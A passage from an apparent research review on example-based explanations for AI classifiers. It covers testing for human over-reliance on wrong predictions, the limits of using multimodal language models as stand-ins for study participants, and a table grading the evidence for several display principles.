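| 2.7%, as with the ordinary X-ray classifier | About 1 | About 360 |

These are minimums, because judgements by the same person or about the same image tend to be alike. Kokje and colleagues kept their model's true error rate, and they acknowledge that this left some comparisons without enough statistical power.

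A practical approach is to start with a small test that includes many AI mistakes, which can show whether a policy for choosing examples makes people accept them. A larger test at the real error rate can then check whether the result holds when mistakes are rare and people may have stopped looking for them.

### Can AI models stand in for participants?

Language models that accept images as well as text could make early tests much cheaper. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five earlier human studies and ran them on 14 such models to check whether the models ranked types of explanation in the same order as people had.

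One of the five was the income task that Chen and colleagues had used. Each model judged 416 cases under three conditions: alone, with a prediction and weighted features, and with a prediction and the two nearest neighbours. People had been most accurate with neighbours, less accurate alone, and least accurate with features. All 14 models produced an order that correlated positively with this one, but only four reproduced it exactly. The positive correlation is weak evidence of agreement, because three of the six possible orders would produce one.

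The test provides little evidence about over-reliance. Kenny and colleagues measured average accuracy without separating the cases where the prediction was wrong, although they could easily have done so. Their study, like the original, had no condition in which people saw predictions without explanations. The cases were also rows of facts, so the test provides no evidence that a model's measure of similarity between two X-rays matches a person's.

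Comparing two selection policies is harder still. Kenny and colleagues show that a stand-in is sure to get the order right if

difference between its errors on the two displays < difference between people's results on them.

For instance, suppose people accept 67% of wrong predictions when shown the nearest examples and 59% when shown none. If a model standing in for people underestimates these rates by 10 and 4 points, it gives 57% and 55%, which is the right order. If it underestimates them by 10 points and 1 point, it gives 57% and 58%, and the more harmful display looks slightly safer. Across 26 comparisons from four of the studies, the models tended to agree with people less often when the human difference was smaller, and two policies that differ only in which past case they pick may well produce small differences.

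A capable model can also be a poor stand-in for a novice. Kenny and colleagues left Chen and colleagues' biography task out of their main results because the models were already very accurate without help. A model that can read chest X-rays wouldn't be misled by the same examples as a layperson who can't read them.

For now, models that stand in for people are useful for discarding bad policies. If a display leads several different models to accept most of the wrong predictions, a designer has good reason to fix it before recruiting participants. A display that passes still needs testing on people, and Kenny and colleagues don't propose replacing those tests.

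### How strong is the evidence for each principle?

| Principle | What it protects against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose examples without using the prediction | Examples that automatically support the model's mistakes | Strong as an argument, but no test has split people's accuracy by model correctness. Average accuracy was lower than with persuasive selection |
| Measure distances in the model that made the prediction | Convincing examples that have nothing to do with the prediction | Argument only |
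| Improve metric alignment | Examples whose likeness people can't see | Good for average accuracy in two tasks. It may make wrong predictions more convincing |
| Show typical cases of the predicted class | Lucky look-alikes that support a wrong prediction | Moderate. Ford and Keane ran one well-controlled experiment on simple digits |
| Show a case between the new one and the boundary | Weak arguments for correct predictions | Weak. Cummins and Bridge tested only how convincing the cases were, and only for right predictions |
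| Show examples from several likely classes | Overlooking the right answer | Moderate. One experiment with 60 people found a large drop in over-reliance and more rejections of right predictions |
| Show whether the model was right about the neighbours | Trusting the model on the kind of case it gets wrong | Suggestive. One study of 26 people, with a clear benefit only when the model had failed on both neighbours |
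| Mark the details that match | Accepting a general likeness | Mixed. Boxes around matching patches helped with birds, but highlighting added to examples didn't help in another bird experiment |
| Show counts of neighbours and overall class proportions | A false idea of how common each class is | Weak. One study of 14 clinicians tested counts together with other features |
| Label atypical cases and show prototypes beside them | Mistaking outliers for typical cases | Argument only, as far as beliefs about the data are concerned |
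| Explain how the policy chose the examples | Taking a selected sample at face value | Mixed. Psychology experiments found partial corrections, but not with AI displays |
| Let users look up other cases | Dependence on the policy's first choice | Weak. The difference that Lee and colleagues found amounts to about one decision |
| Ask people to judge first | Advice that shapes the first impression | Mixed. Kokje and colleagues found fewer people talked into mistakes but more agreement with wrong predictions, and no examples were involved |
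| Test on the model's own mistakes before use | Harm that average accuracy conceals | Strong as an argument, since the arithmetic shows that averages can hide large increases in over-reliance |
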